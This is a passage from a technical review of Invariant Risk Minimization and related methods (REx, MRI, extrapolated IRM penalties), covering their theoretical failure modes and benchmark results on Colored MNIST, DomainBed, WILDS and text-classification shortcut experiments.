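| Full IRM | 0.80, 0 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRMv1, unlimited penalty | 0.63, 0.33 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| Always zero | 0, 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

IRMv1 relies on colour more than ERM does, and the reliance grows as the penalty weight rises. Adding training environments does not change the solution as long as colour is wrong less than 28% of the time in each. The extra reliance on colour harms only the predictor's confidence. All three trained predictors still follow shape when shape and colour disagree, so they give the same yes-or-no answers.

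The extra predictor passes because its errors in two cases cancel exactly in the derivative. When shape and colour both indicate $+1$, it predicts 0.96, while the average label is 0.95 in the first environment and 0.93 in the second. When shape indicates $+1$ and colour indicates $-1$, it predicts 0.29, while the averages are 0.38 and 0.50. The first prediction is too high and the second is too low, so no single rescaling can correct both. A nonlinear classifier could, which is why the full constraint rejects this predictor.

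By the same algebra, the extra solutions exist only if the robust feature is wrong less than about 14.6% of the time. The standard Colored MNIST flips 25% of its labels, so it doesn't have these extra solutions.

Neural networks showed a weaker form of the problem. The researchers trained 100 networks with random settings for each method. On the standard Colored MNIST, IRMv1 had a much lower test loss than ERM. On the version with 10% label noise, the two methods performed about equally, and choosing the network with the best training objective gave a test loss close to that of always predicting zero. With ideal optimisation, IRMv1 should have done worse than ERM on this version. Its failure became clearer with an architecture that processed shape and colour separately.

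One fix is to test calibration by checking, separately at each level of confidence, whether predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (Yoshida and Slavakis, 2025) reviews 2021 work that linked calibration in several environments to invariance and added a calibration penalty to ERM. It also describes BLOC-IRM, a 2023 method that simplifies IRM's inner problem instead of replacing it with a gradient penalty.

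The full constraint also has weaknesses. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* gives an example with two invariant predictors, $0.3X_1$ and $0.3X_2$. The first has a loss of 0.47 in every environment. The second has a loss of $0.47 + 0.09\theta$, where $\theta$ varies by environment and determines how often $X_2$ is zero and therefore uninformative. If $\theta$ is negative in every training environment, IRM selects $0.3X_2$, which has a higher loss wherever $\theta$ is positive, by at most 0.03. This happens even though the training environments are enough to identify every invariance correctly. A strong enough REx penalty would favour $0.3X_1$ here, because only that predictor has the same risk in every environment.

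Sampling error can also make the penalties fail. One calculation started with three environments in which the scalar constraint selects the robust rule, then changed the error rates of shape and colour by at most half a percentage point, as a finite sample might. After that change, only the predictor that always outputs zero satisfied the constraint exactly. A penalty with a finite weight allows small violations, so the weight should rise only as the amount of data grows.

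### A network that fits every example

Large networks can often fit every training label, including the noisy ones. If a model does this with zero loss on each example, its risk is zero in every environment and rescaling its output cannot lower it. Both penalties are therefore zero, as they are for a shortcut that copies the label. The IRMv1 and V-REx objectives are then zero at every penalty weight, whatever features the model uses.

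On Colored MNIST, one network could use colour and memorise the 15% of examples that colour gets wrong, while another could use shape and memorise the 25% that shape gets wrong. Both would fit every training example, so neither penalty can distinguish them, and the colour network has less to memorise.

Cross-entropy never quite reaches zero, but the penalty still fades quickly. If every example has a score of size $m$ with the correct sign, the IRMv1 penalty in each environment is

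$$\left(\frac{m}{1 + e^m}\right)^2.$$

The penalty is about 0.0011 at $m = 5$ and 0.0000002 at $m = 10$. With a weight of 10,000, it adds 11 to the objective at $m = 5$ and 0.002 at $m = 10$. A network that already classifies every example correctly can therefore remove the penalty by raising its scores.

This argument leaves open whether some better penalty could make a memorising model invariant. Wald, Yona and colleagues (2022), in *Malign Overfitting*, prove that in some simple settings no method can. They study linear classifiers on inputs that follow

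$$x \mid y \sim \mathcal{N}(y\mu_c + y\theta\mu_s,\ \sigma^2 I),$$

where $\mu_c$ is the direction of the robust feature, $\mu_s$ is the direction of the shortcut, and $\theta$ changes with the environment. A classifier's robust error is its highest error rate for any $\theta$ between −1 and 1.

Suppose $\theta$ is 1 in the first environment and 0 in the second, and there are far more dimensions than examples. A learned classifier then behaves like a weighted sum of the training inputs, each multiplied by its label. Every example from the first environment adds some of the shortcut to this sum, so the shortcut disappears only if the weights on those examples add up to about zero. But the classifier can label those examples correctly by a clear margin only if their total weight is positive. A classifier that achieves this margin therefore still uses the shortcut, and if the shortcut is strong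 enough relative to the robust feature, reversing it makes the classifier wrong at least half the time.

The theorem covers any two sample sizes above 65 and arbitrarily small positive margins, with a condition on $\theta$ in the second environment. For each case, there are settings in which three things hold with high probability: a method that does not fit every example achieves a robust error as low as desired, a simple average of the examples fits them all, and every learning rule that fits them all by the given margin has a robust error of at least 50%. An invariant classifier that fits all the data exists in these settings, but the data do not contain enough information to identify it.

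The result rules out a general guarantee, but it covers only linear models with particular signal strengths, so it does not show that every memorising network must fail. In simulations with 800 examples from one environment and 100 from the other, IRMv1, V-REx and three related methods had better robust accuracy than ERM when there were few dimensions. Once there were enough dimensions for all of them to fit the training data perfectly, their advantage shrank, and IRMv1 became almost identical to ERM. Wald and colleagues also prove that, on data a linear model can separate, IRMv1 with a vanishing amount of weight decay converges to the classifier with the largest margin. Its penalty therefore distinguishes between perfect fits by their margin.

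The proposed fix has two stages. The first trains a separate classifier for each environment on half of that environment's data, and each classifier may fit its half perfectly. The second combines the two classifiers' outputs using two adjustable weights, chosen on the other half of the data under an invariance constraint. Two weights are too few to memorise the data, so the constraint remains effective.

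Wald and colleagues tried a version of this on the Waterbirds images, penalising the difference in missed waterbirds between water and land backgrounds. In ordinary training, the penalty reduced this difference only when the model had fewer than about 1,000 features. At about that size, the model began to fit every example. The two-stage method reduced the difference by 20% on average, regardless of the number of features. Because the test used a fairness penalty rather than IRM or REx, it supports the general idea more than a particular fix for either method. Other researchers tried pruning the network, or comparing distributions over models instead of single models.

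### A separate region for each environment

IRM requires the average label for a given feature value to be the same in all environments where that value occurs. If no value occurs in more than one environment, the requirement holds trivially because there is nothing to compare.

Colored MNIST can illustrate this if each image has a mark in the corner showing its training environment. A network can then use both the mark and the colour to give the best colour score for each environment: ±1.39 in the first and ±2.20 in the second. Each score matches the true odds, and no score appears in both environments, so the same final classifier is optimal in both and the IRM penalty is zero. The cross-entropy is 0.50 in the first environment and 0.33 in the second, compared with 0.56 in each for the best model that uses shape. IRM therefore selects the shortcut at any penalty weight, even though colour's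 link to the label varies between environments.

REx would penalise the gap between the risks of 0.50 and 0.33. But the network can close the gap by making underconfident predictions in the second environment, which raises its risk there to 0.50. The risks then sum to 1.00, which is still below the 1.12 for shape.

Rosenfeld and colleagues had used a similar idea in their nonlinear counterexample, where the environments barely overlapped, so the model could treat familiar and unfamiliar inputs differently. Guo, Zhang and colleagues built the CMNIST+ dataset to test whether networks find such solutions in training (*Out-of-distribution Prediction with Invariant Risk Minimization*, 2021). It has three colours, and 90% of the labels are 1 in the first training environment but 10% in the second. Colour therefore helps to predict both the label and the environment, and a parameter $\rho$ sets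 how strongly. In the original dataset, colour carries almost no information about the environment, and Guo and colleagues think this is why IRM works there.

Their repair adds a second penalty, called conditional distribution matching, which makes the features of each class have similar distributions in all environments. A representation that encodes the environment breaks this rule. The researchers measured the difference between distributions in two ways, with a statistical distance (MMD) and with an adversarial network trained to predict the environment. The table gives test accuracy for models chosen using only the training environments.

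| Method | $\rho = 0.8$ | $\rho = 0.85$ | $\rho = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 30.2% | 27.8% | 24.6% |
| IRM | 58.0% | 50.6% | 49.3% |
| Adversarial matching alone | 30.4% | 29.5% | 25.5% |
| IRM with MMD matching | 67.1% | 58.5% | 49.0% |
| IRM with adversarial matching | 70.2% | 63.9% | 49.3% |
| ERM on greyscale images | 73.1% | 73.5% | 73.6% |

The combination helps at the two lower settings of $\rho$. At $\rho = 0.9$ it adds nothing, and all the IRM models do no better than guessing.

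However, CMNIST+ does not fully isolate the mechanism. Guo and colleagues treat the link from shape to label as fixed, with shape predicting the label correctly 75% of the time. If each shape had either a 75% or a 25% chance of label 1, no mixture of shapes could make 90% of an environment's labels 1. The average label for a given shape must therefore differ between the two environments, and a strict IRM constraint would rule out shape as well. This imbalance is the same at every $\rho$, so it can't be the only reason accuracy falls as $\rho$ rises.

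The researchers also tried balancing the classes within each environment, and IRM still failed. But balancing creates a different problem. Whether a digit is red then predicts the label equally well in both environments, so comparing them cannot expose the shortcut. The logic of the constraint is better evidence for this failure than the accuracy curve.

Matching features within each class can also reject a robust feature if the mix of examples within a class changes, as described earlier for domain adaptation.

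### When the shortcut adds no information

In the examples that favour IRM, the label is noisy and the shortcut contains information about it that the robust feature lacks. In human-labelled images, by contrast, the animal's shape usually determines whether the label is "cow", and the background adds no information. *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* calls such robust features "fully informative" and shows that invariance alone may then fail to exclude the shortcut in classification.

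Its example has two inputs that are each 0 or 1. The label equals the robust feature, $x_r$, and the shortcut, $x_s$, agrees with it more than half the time, at a rate that varies by environment. Consider the classifiers that answer 1 when

$$w_r x_r + w_s x_s \geq \tfrac{1}{2}(w_r + w_s).$$

If $w_r$ is greater than the absolute value of $w_s$, the classifier is right on all four combinations of inputs, so it makes no errors in any training environment. No function applied to its output can improve it, so it satisfies IRM's constraint even with infinitely many environments. The shortcut causes errors only when its value falls outside the training range. With $w_r = 1$ and $w_s = 0.5$, an input with $x_r = 1$ and $x_s = -3$ gets a total of −0.5, which is below the threshold of 0.75, so the classifier gets it wrong.

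This cannot happen in linear regression without noise, because any weight on the shortcut would cause error. In classification, a score can change without crossing the threshold, so a model can put some weight on the shortcut and still classify every example correctly.

Among equally accurate classifiers, the information bottleneck selects the one whose representation carries the least information. If the shortcut $x_s$ agrees with the robust feature $x_r$ in 90% of cases, the sum $x_r + 0.5x_s$ takes four values and carries 1.47 bits. Setting the shortcut's weight $w_s$ to 0 leaves two values and 1 bit, so the bottleneck removes the shortcut.

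The paper's results for linear classification all assume that the robust features stay within their training range. The results depend on whether those features are fully informative and whether the shortcuts also stay within their training range.

| Robust features fully informative? | Shortcuts stay in range? | ERM | IRM | ERM with bottleneck | IRM with bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Works | Works | Works | Works |
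| Yes | No | Fails | Fails | Works | Works |
| No | Yes | Fails | Works | Fails | Works |
| No | No | Fails | Fails | Fails | Works |

Only the combination works in all four cases. If the robust features can also take values outside their training range, and a gap separates the classes in training, no algorithm is guaranteed to classify new inputs correctly. Several boundaries separate the training classes equally well, and they may classify a new input differently.

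This analysis explains why IRM had earlier done no better than ERM on the version of Colored MNIST where the digit always determined the label. The repair works only if the robust feature is simpler than the shortcut, or at least if the shortcut adds information to the robust feature. The previous section described the opposite case, constructed in 2022, in which the shortcut is the more compact feature and the bottleneck selects the shortcut.

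### Reversing the condition

*The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (2022) responds to IRM's failures with a reciprocal principle. IRM holds fixed the average label for each prediction. The reciprocal condition holds fixed the average prediction for each label:

$$\mathbb{E}[f(X^e) \mid Y^e = y] \quad \text{is the same for every environment } e.$$

The two-input counterexample shows one advantage of requiring the average prediction for a given label to be equal across environments. IRMv1's condition is quadratic in the weights, which is why it has extra solutions with $a = 0.625$. For the same predictor, the average prediction when $Y = 1$ is $0.8a + sb$, which is linear in the weights and is equal at $s = 0.6$ and $s = 0.5$ only if $b = 0$. Minimising the risk then gives $a = 0.8$, the robust rule. The requirement is also unaffected by class proportions, which caused problems in CMNIST+.

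The reciprocal condition fails to rule out the shortcut in a case where IRM does well. In the two-variable example, where $X_1$ causes $Y$ and $Y$ causes $X_2$, the average of $X_1$ for a given $Y$ is $Y/2$ and the average of $X_2$ is $Y$, whatever the noise variance. Every linear rule therefore meets the condition, so minimising the risk returns the ERM solution. Whether to fix the label given the features or the features given the label depends on how the data arose.

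The paper compares MRI-v1, the practical form of its method, with IRMv1 on two versions of Colored MNIST. It trains each with a penalty method and with an augmented Lagrangian method, which adjusts the strength of the constraint during training. The figures are test risks.

| Method | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 1.44 | 0.73 |
| IRMv1, penalty | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| IRMv1, augmented Lagrangian | 0.69 | 0.47 |
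| MRI-v1, penalty | 0.66 | 0.40 |
| MRI-v1, augmented Lagrangian | 0.64 | 0.29 |
| Oracle | 0.58 | 0.24 |

A model that always gives each label a probability of one half has a risk of 0.69. IRMv1 with the penalty method had this risk in training as well, so it had evidently collapsed to that constant prediction. Part of MRI-v1's lead therefore comes from a poor IRM run. When both methods use the better optimiser, MRI-v1 is still well ahead on the second version but only slightly ahead on the first.

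### Extrapolating the IRM penalty

Yoshida and Slavakis return to the gradient penalty and generalise the argument about memorising networks. A model does not have to reach zero loss for the penalty to lose its force. If the derivative $g$ of an environment's risk with respect to the dummy classifier changes at a rate of at most $L$, then moving the classifier by $g/L$ lowers the risk by at least $g^2/2L$. The risk cannot fall below zero, so

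$$g^2 \leq 2L R^e.$$

For example, with $L = 1$ and a risk of 0.01, the penalty is at most 0.02. When training environments are so similar that a shortcut gives a low risk in all of them, the penalty is also small and may become large only in the test environment. Large networks make this worse because they reach low risks more easily.

The proposed remedy combines IRM with the extrapolation in REx. That extrapolation works because risk is an average over examples, whereas the IRMv1 penalty is the square of an average. Yoshida and Slavakis instead square the derivative for each example and then average:

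$$J_e = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\nabla_{w \mid w = 1}\, \ell(w \cdot \Phi(X^e), Y^e)\right)^2\right].$$

$J_e$ is never smaller than the original penalty. Of the two new methods, mm-IRMv1 takes the worst case over combinations of the $J_e$ with some negative weights, as MM-REx does with risks. v-IRMv1 adds the variance of the $J_e$ to their sum, as V-REx does with risks.

The first tests used linear models with five robust features and five shortcuts. A parameter $e$ set both the spread of the robust features and the noise in the shortcuts. The table gives the mean squared error of the weights on the robust features, averaged over three runs. A model that ignored those features would have an error of 1.

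| Values of $e$ in training | IRMv1 | v-IRMv1 | mm-IRMv1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 and 2 | 0.49 ± 0.84 | 0.41 ± 0.65 | 0.22 ± 0.37 |
| 0.2 and 1 | 0.80 ± 0.15 | 0.50 ± 0.14 | 0.22 ± 0.06 |
| 0.2 and 0.6 | 1.42 ± 0.09 | 1.15 ± 0.02 | 1.01 ± 0.31 |

The middle row shows the clearest success. In the last row, where the environments are most alike, even the best method does no better than one that gives the robust features no weight.

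The second set of tests used ResNet-18, an image network with about 11.7 million parameters, on two coloured datasets and two collections of natural images. The collections were PACS, which contains photographs, cartoons, sketches and paintings, and VLCS, which combines photographs from four sources.

| Method | Colored MNIST | Colored Fashion-MNIST | PACS | VLCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 30.9% | 28.4% | 76.7% | 57.7% |
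| IRMv1 | 64.7% ± 0.5 | 74.3% ± 1.1 | 75.5% ± 1.4 | 58.4% ± 0.5 |
| v-IRMv1 | 68.1% ± 0.4 | 74.8% ± 0.5 | 75.9% ± 3.8 | 58.4% ± 2.1 |
| mm-IRMv1 | 66.8% ± 0.6 | 73.5% ± 0.4 | 72.7% ± 3.9 | 59.0% ± 1.1 |

The average over the four datasets rose from 68.2% for IRMv1 to 69.3% for v-IRMv1, mostly because of Colored MNIST. The other differences are within the reported spread. On PACS, ERM had a higher average than either new method. For the two coloured datasets, the researchers chose their models using validation data from the test environment, which a real user would not have.

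Which of the two new methods does better depends on the size of the model. With a network of 0.3 million parameters, mm-IRMv1 had the best Colored MNIST accuracy, at 67.0%, but with ResNet-18 it did worse than v-IRMv1. Yoshida and Slavakis attribute this to the maximum in mm-IRMv1's penalty, which can switch abruptly from one environment to another during training.

In the last 50 passes through the Colored MNIST data, IRMv1's training penalty was close to zero, while the new methods had higher training penalties and better test accuracy. A low training penalty is therefore poor evidence that a network has become invariant.

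The new penalties do not remove the underlying problem. If a network fits every example exactly, each example's derivative is zero, so every $J_e$ is zero, as are their variance and every weighted combination of them. They also penalise robust features for label noise, which IRMv1 does not. On Colored MNIST, the best model that uses only shape has an IRMv1 penalty of zero but a $J_e$ of 0.23 in both environments, because individual labels still differ from its predictions. $J_e$ is zero only if every example either has a score of zero or is fitted exactly. The extrapolation is also limited to extending differences that already exist between the training environments.

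## Do IRM and REx beat ordinary training in experiments?

A model that relies on a shortcut can have a low penalty and high accuracy on its training data, so researchers can't use either figure to choose the penalty weight. They could choose it by trying several weights and keeping the one that works best in the test environment, but IRM and REx are meant for cases where nobody has data from that environment. Any comparison with ordinary training (ERM) therefore depends on how the researchers chose the settings.

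### Choosing settings without the test environment

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, argue that a method without a procedure for choosing its settings is incomplete. Both of them co-wrote the original IRM paper. They compare three procedures:

1. Hold back a fifth of the data from each training environment, pool these samples and keep the model that is most accurate on them.
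2. Leave out one training environment at a time, train on the rest and score the model on the missing one. Keep the settings with the best average score and retrain on all the training environments.
3. Keep the model that is most accurate on a sample from the test environment.

The first procedure assumes that the test data resemble the training data. The second assumes that the training and test environments come from the same population. The third is an "oracle" that uses test data a real user would not have. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz include it for reference, limit each method to 20 evaluations on the test data, and do not accept it as a valid way to compare methods.

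On the standard Colored MNIST, only the oracle procedure selects the right model, which uses shape. On held-back training data, a colour model scores 85% and a shape model at most 75%, so choosing the model by accuracy on that data selects the colour model. Leaving out one training environment for validation gives the same scores, because colour also predicts the label there. It also leaves only one environment for training, so IRM and REx have nothing to compare.

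In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, Krueger and colleagues cross out the Colored MNIST scores that came from tuning on the test set. These scores show that a method can produce a model that ignores colour, but not that a user without test data could have found that model.

### DomainBed

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built a set of tests called DomainBed to compare methods under equal conditions. The first release, in 2020, had seven image datasets and nine methods, including ERM and IRM. For each dataset, they held out each environment in turn for testing and trained on the others. They tried 20 random combinations of settings for each method and test environment, and repeated the whole study three times with new random choices, training 45,900 networks in total.

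For photographs and drawings, they used ResNet-50, a larger network than most earlier studies had used, and varied the training images with random crops, flips and colour changes. For the two MNIST datasets, they used a small network and left out these random changes.

The first release did not include REx. Krueger and colleagues later ran V-REx on the four datasets that needed the least compute, using held-back training data to choose settings. Three of these datasets appeared in earlier sections, and the fourth, Office-Home, has 65 classes of images in four styles.

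| Method | Colored MNIST | VLCS | PACS | Office-Home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 52.0% ± 0.1 | 77.4% ± 0.3 | 85.7% ± 0.5 | 67.5% ± 0.5 |
| IRM | 51.8% ± 0.1 | 78.1% ± 0.0 | 84.4% ± 1.1 | 66.6% ± 1.0 |
| V-REx | 52.1% ± 0.1 | 77.9% ± 0.5 | 85.8% ± 0.6 | 66.7% ± 0.5 |

Neither penalty gives a consistent advantage. Across DomainBed's seven datasets, ERM averaged 67.0% accuracy and IRM 66.0%, and the best of the nine methods reached 67.2%. Most of IRM's deficit comes from DomainNet, a large collection of images in six styles, on which IRM scored 35.7% and ERM 41.2%. On another of the datasets, the camera-trap photographs of Beery and colleagues, IRM scored 47.9% and ERM 47.2%, a difference within the reported errors.

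ERM's scores were surprising at the time because they beat every earlier published average on the four datasets for which Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz made the comparison. The two researchers suspect that the larger network, altered training images and careful tuning made the difference, and they note that other methods might gain from the same techniques. For example, REx's earlier published accuracy on PACS was 71.1%, compared with 85.8% for V-REx in DomainBed. The change of network and protocol probably accounts for most of that 15-point rise, whereas replacing ERM with V-REx under the same protocol adds 0.1 points. Comparing scores from different papers is therefore a poor way to judge the penalties.

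### Why Colored MNIST scores only 52%

The original IRM paper reported a test accuracy of 66.9% on Colored MNIST, far above IRM's 51.8% in DomainBed. The DomainBed figure averages three tests, only one of which matches the original paper's test. The table shows the three tests separately, by how often colour indicates the wrong label in the test environment.

| Method | Settings chosen on | Colour wrong 10% | Colour wrong 20% | Colour wrong 90% | Average |
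|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | Held-back training data | 72.7% | 73.2% | 10.0% | 52.0% |
| IRM | Held-back training data | 72.0% | 73.2% | 10.1% | 51.8% |
| ERM | Left-out environments | 46.0% | 46.6% | 10.0% | 34.2% |
| IRM | Left-out environments | 49.3% | 49.5% | 10.0% | 36.3% |
| ERM | Test environment | 72.3% | 73.1% | 30.0% | 58.5% |
| IRM | Test environment | 72.7% | 72.8% | 65.2% | 70.2% |

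In the first two tests, colour is reversed in one of the two training environments. Once the data are pooled, colour predicts the label correctly only 45% or 50% of the time, so it is of little use to ERM, which learns shape instead. In the third test, which is the original one, selection on held-back training data picks a model that relies on colour for both methods, and accuracy falls to 10%.

IRM's 20 trials produced some models that largely ignored colour, but the selection procedure discarded them. With settings chosen on the test environment instead, IRM reached 65.2% accuracy, close to the original paper's claim and 35 points above ERM.

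The scores near 50% for left-out environments probably have a different cause. Suppose colour indicates the wrong label 20% of the time in one training environment and 90% of the time in the other. A network trained on either one alone learns to use colour, then scores only 10% or 20% on the other, where the link between colour and label is reversed. A network that has learned nothing scores 50%, so the procedure favours settings under which the network fails to learn.

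On the other six datasets, IRM averaged 69.0% and ERM 70.7% even with settings chosen on the test environment, so better tuning would not have closed the gap. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz point out that in these datasets the environment changes how the images look but probably not the link between image and label. IRM is not expected to help with this kind of change, called covariate shift. REx is supposed to help with it, but V-REx averaged 76.8% on VLCS, PACS and Office-Home, compared with 76.9% for ERM.

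### Groupings from real use

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz acknowledge the objection that PACS and similar datasets are unrealistic, since anyone who needed to classify cartoons would simply label some. They suggest medical images from different hospitals as a better test.

*WILDS* (2020) collects ten datasets of this kind, in which the environments come from the way people gather or use the data. The table describes five of them. In each, the model is tested on environments that were not in the training data.

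| Task | Environments | Number in training |
|---|---|---|
| Identify an animal in a photograph | Camera traps | Over 200 |
| Identify the genetic treatment of cells | Experimental batches | 33 |
| Predict the star rating of a product review | Reviewers | 5,008 |
| Predict the next piece of a program | Code repositories | Over 5,300 |
| Predict the results of laboratory tests on a molecule | Groups of molecules with similar structure | Over 40,000 |

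A sixth task, detecting tumours in lymph-node tissue, uses images from five hospitals. Earlier research suggests that differences in how hospitals stain the tissue cause most of the variation between similar images.

According to the summary by Grunenwald and colleagues, IRM had no consistent advantage over standard training in *WILDS*. Some tasks have thousands of environments, so a shortage of them cannot explain this result for every task. But the environments can be small. In one task, each environment is an experimental batch with one image for each of 1,139 treatments, which is little data for judging whether a feature's link to a particular treatment has changed. Also, no one chose the environments because a known shortcut varied between them.

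### From artificial to natural shortcuts in language

Dranker, He and Belinkov (2021), in *IRM—when it works and when it doesn’t*, made the test more realistic step by step. Their task was natural language inference, in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second ("entailment"), contradicts it or does neither. Datasets for this task contain well-known shortcuts. Pairs that share many words are usually labelled "entailment", and pairs with a negation in the second sentence are often labelled "contradiction".

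The first experiment replaced the sentences with strings of one or two letters. An added letter matched the label 80% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other, while the correct rule matched the noisy training labels about 75% of the time. The test data had no label noise and reversed the relationship between the added letter and the label. ERM scored 0% and IRM scored 100%.

The second experiment used SNLI, a dataset of real sentence pairs, and the language model BERT. Dranker and colleagues put one of three artificial marker words in front of the second sentence. The marker matched the label 70% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other. They trained the reference model in the table on the same sentences without markers.

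| Model | Marker right 80% of the time | Marker right 33% | Marker always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 90.0% | 89.3% | 88.9% |
| ERM | 93.5% | 85.2% | 79.2% |
| IRM | 92.3% | 87.2% | 83.5% |

When the marker is always wrong, ERM falls 9.8 points below the reference model and IRM falls 5.4 points below, so IRM recovers less than half of the lost accuracy. The room for improvement was small because the sentences alone allow about 90% accuracy and the marker only 80%. The shortcut was therefore less useful to ERM than it is in Colored MNIST, where colour is the better predictor.

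In the third experiment the shortcuts were natural, so the researchers could not set their strength by inserting words. Instead they trained a deliberately limited model that received only the suspected shortcut, such as the second sentence without the first. They sorted the training examples into those that this model labelled correctly with confidence, those it labelled wrongly with confidence, and those on which it had no strong preference. Drawing $m$, $n$ and $k$ examples from the three groups gives an environment with

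$$\text{strength} = \frac{m}{m+n}, \qquad \text{prevalence} = \frac{m+n}{m+n+k}.$$

For example, in an environment with 630 correct, 70 wrong and 300 neutral examples, the shortcut applies to 70% of examples and is right for 90% of those.

IRM again outperformed ERM on the shifted test data, but Dranker and colleagues describe the advantage as small and report that IRM's results varied widely between random seeds. IRM tended to do better when the shortcut was strong and affected many examples, and the training set was large. If any of these conditions was missing, IRM became less stable and ERM did better. Earlier studies had overlooked how common the shortcut was, which matters because a rare shortcut has little effect on the average loss or its gradient in any environment, even if its link to the label changes a great deal.

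### Nine artificial shortcuts in text

Grunenwald and colleagues return to controlled shortcuts and ask whether it matters how the shortcut arises. As in their test with actors' names, they train only a linear layer on top of a frozen language model, once with ERM and once with IRMv1. The frozen model, DistilBERT, has about 66 million parameters and turns each text into 768 numbers. The three tasks are telling helpful book reviews from unhelpful ones, sorting news articles into four topics, and telling thrillers from romances by their plot descriptions. Each dataset has about 87,000 to 128,000 texts.

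For every task they created a shortcut in three ways:

- **From the label.** They inserted words such as "moon" or "sun" in front of common words like "the" and "of". The inserted word matched the label 70% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other. They also gave 20% of the training examples random label errors.
- **From a hidden cause.** A random variable, which the model never receives, influenced the label and also determined the inserted word. The word misreported this variable 1% of the time in one environment and 10% in the other.
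- **From selection.** They inserted nothing and instead chose which texts to keep. For the book reviews, 70% or 90% of the texts they kept were either helpful and favourable or unhelpful and unfavourable. For the other two tasks, the shortcut was the length of the text.

In the test data they reversed the shortcut completely. The table gives test accuracy, with ERM first and IRM second.

| Source of the shortcut | Book reviews | News topics | Film genres |
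|---|---|---|---|
| Label | 11.7%, 67.2% | 41.7%, 79.8% | 14.7%, 72.8% |
| Hidden cause | 50.1%, 63.8% | 24.4%, 69.9% | 62.2%, 69.1% |
| Selection | 54.4%, 72.1% | 75.6%, 83.6% | 20.9%, 70.1% |

IRM leads in all nine cases, by 6.9 to 58.1 points, but as noted earlier, it trails by 2.2 to 11.7 points on data that resemble the training set. Whether the gain outweighs the loss depends on how often the shortcut reverses. If future data mixed the two kinds, then by these figures IRM would have the higher overall accuracy once reversed examples made up more than about 4% of the mixture in the most favourable case (film genres, shortcut from the label) and about 36% in the least favourable (news topics, shortcut from selection).

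In a further experiment, the researchers kept the shortcut's average strength at 85% and varied the gap between the environments. A gap of 20 points, for example, meant strengths of 75% and 95%. Even a small gap was often enough for IRM to begin discarding the shortcut, and its test accuracy tended to rise as the gap widened. In another experiment, they increased the label noise. With the label-based shortcut on film genres, ERM's test accuracy fell from 51.6% without noise to 7.5% with 25% noise, while IRM's rose slightly, from 68.5% to 73.8%. Noise makes the text less useful relative to the shortcut, so ERM relies more on the shortcut, but noise doesn't change which feature is stable across environments.

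### How secure are these gains?

The researchers chose the penalty weight by its accuracy on the shifted data, which amounts to the oracle procedure. Choosing it this way probably matters less here than on Colored MNIST, because they used one weight, 100, for all nine experiments. They tried weights of 50, 75, 100 and 125 at four levels of label noise. For the shortcuts from labels and from selection, all four weights beat ERM in 23 of the 24 combinations of shortcut, dataset and noise.

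The exception was news topics with a label-based shortcut and no label noise, where ERM scored 80.7% and IRM with the chosen penalty weight scored 73.3%. When the text predicts the label well, ERM can be accurate without the shortcut, and a heavy penalty can lower accuracy overall.

The paper's results conflict for shortcuts that come from a hidden cause. In the search over penalty weights, ERM beat IRM at every weight, dataset and noise level. On the book reviews with 20% noise, ERM scored 75.2% and IRM at most 72.3%. Yet in the main results IRM leads by 13.7 points on that dataset, and according to the text, every version of IRM consistently outperformed ERM. This unexplained discrepancy makes the three gains in the middle row of the table less reliable than the other six.

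### Gender in biographies

The nine shortcuts are artificial, so Grunenwald and colleagues also used Bias in Bios, a collection of about 397,000 short biographies labelled with profession and gender. The model had to tell apart two professions, one with mostly male biographies and one with mostly female ones. It could infer gender from names and pronouns, although gender was not a separate input.

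Gender and profession are naturally linked in these biographies, but the researchers set the strength of the link in each environment by resampling. Gender matched the profession's majority 99% of the time in one training environment, 80% in the other, and never in the test data. The researchers also flipped 25% of the training labels, because profession-specific words would otherwise predict the label better than gender.

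| Professions | ERM | IRM |
|---|---|---|
| Five pairs with similar biographies | 28.3% | 72.3% |
| Five pairs with dissimilar biographies | 58.4% | 85.3% |
| All ten pairs | 43.35% | 78.78% |

IRM had the higher average for every pair, though for DJs and paralegals its lead was 6.6 points with a standard deviation of 13.2. The gain is larger for similar professions because ERM relies more on gender when the rest of the text distinguishes them less clearly. For attorneys and paralegals, the most similar pair, IRM raised accuracy from 8.4% to 47.1%, still slightly worse than guessing.

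In a further test with six professions, run only once, ERM scored 70.6% on the reversed data, where guessing would give about 17%. Only a quarter of its predictions followed the misleading gender cue. ERM will not necessarily depend on a feature just because it is strongly linked to the label in training.

The penalty weight for the profession pairs was 1,000, ten times the weight in the nine artificial tests. Grunenwald and colleagues attribute the increase to the strong signal from profession-specific words and the diffuse way text reveals gender, but they describe no procedure for choosing the weight.

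### Actors' names and the choice of penalty

In the experiment with actors' names in film reviews, misleading names had only a small average effect on IRM's accuracy at a penalty weight of 100, because two opposite effects partly cancelled out. Adding Morgan Freeman's name, which the training data linked to praise, to negative reviews lowered accuracy by 14.8 points. Adding Adam Sandler's name, which the training data linked to criticism, to positive reviews raised it by 5.1 points.

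The heavy penalty therefore reversed the model's response to one name but left much of its response to the other. At a weight of 75, one name caused a loss of 12.4 points and the other a gain of 0.1, so the second had almost no effect. Under ERM, the names caused losses of 22.1 and 15.1 points. Grunenwald and colleagues suggest that the frozen language model may already associate the two actors with sentiment to different degrees.

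Overall accuracy hides the difference between the methods for another reason: the test data include reviews with helpful names as well as misleading ones.

| Reviews | ERM | IRM, weight 100 |
|---|---|---|
| No added name | 75.9% | 71.6% |
| Name agrees with the sentiment | 87.0% | 72.6% |
| Name contradicts the sentiment | 57.4% | 67.1% |

The best weight also depended on how common the names were. When 10% of training reviews had an inserted name, a weight of 10 gave the highest overall accuracy, 74.1%, compared with 73.2% for ERM. When 25% had one, weights of 25 and 50 tied for the highest at 72.8%, compared with 71.7% for ERM. A user who did not know how common the shortcut was would have had trouble choosing a weight.

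### Constructed environments and natural groupings

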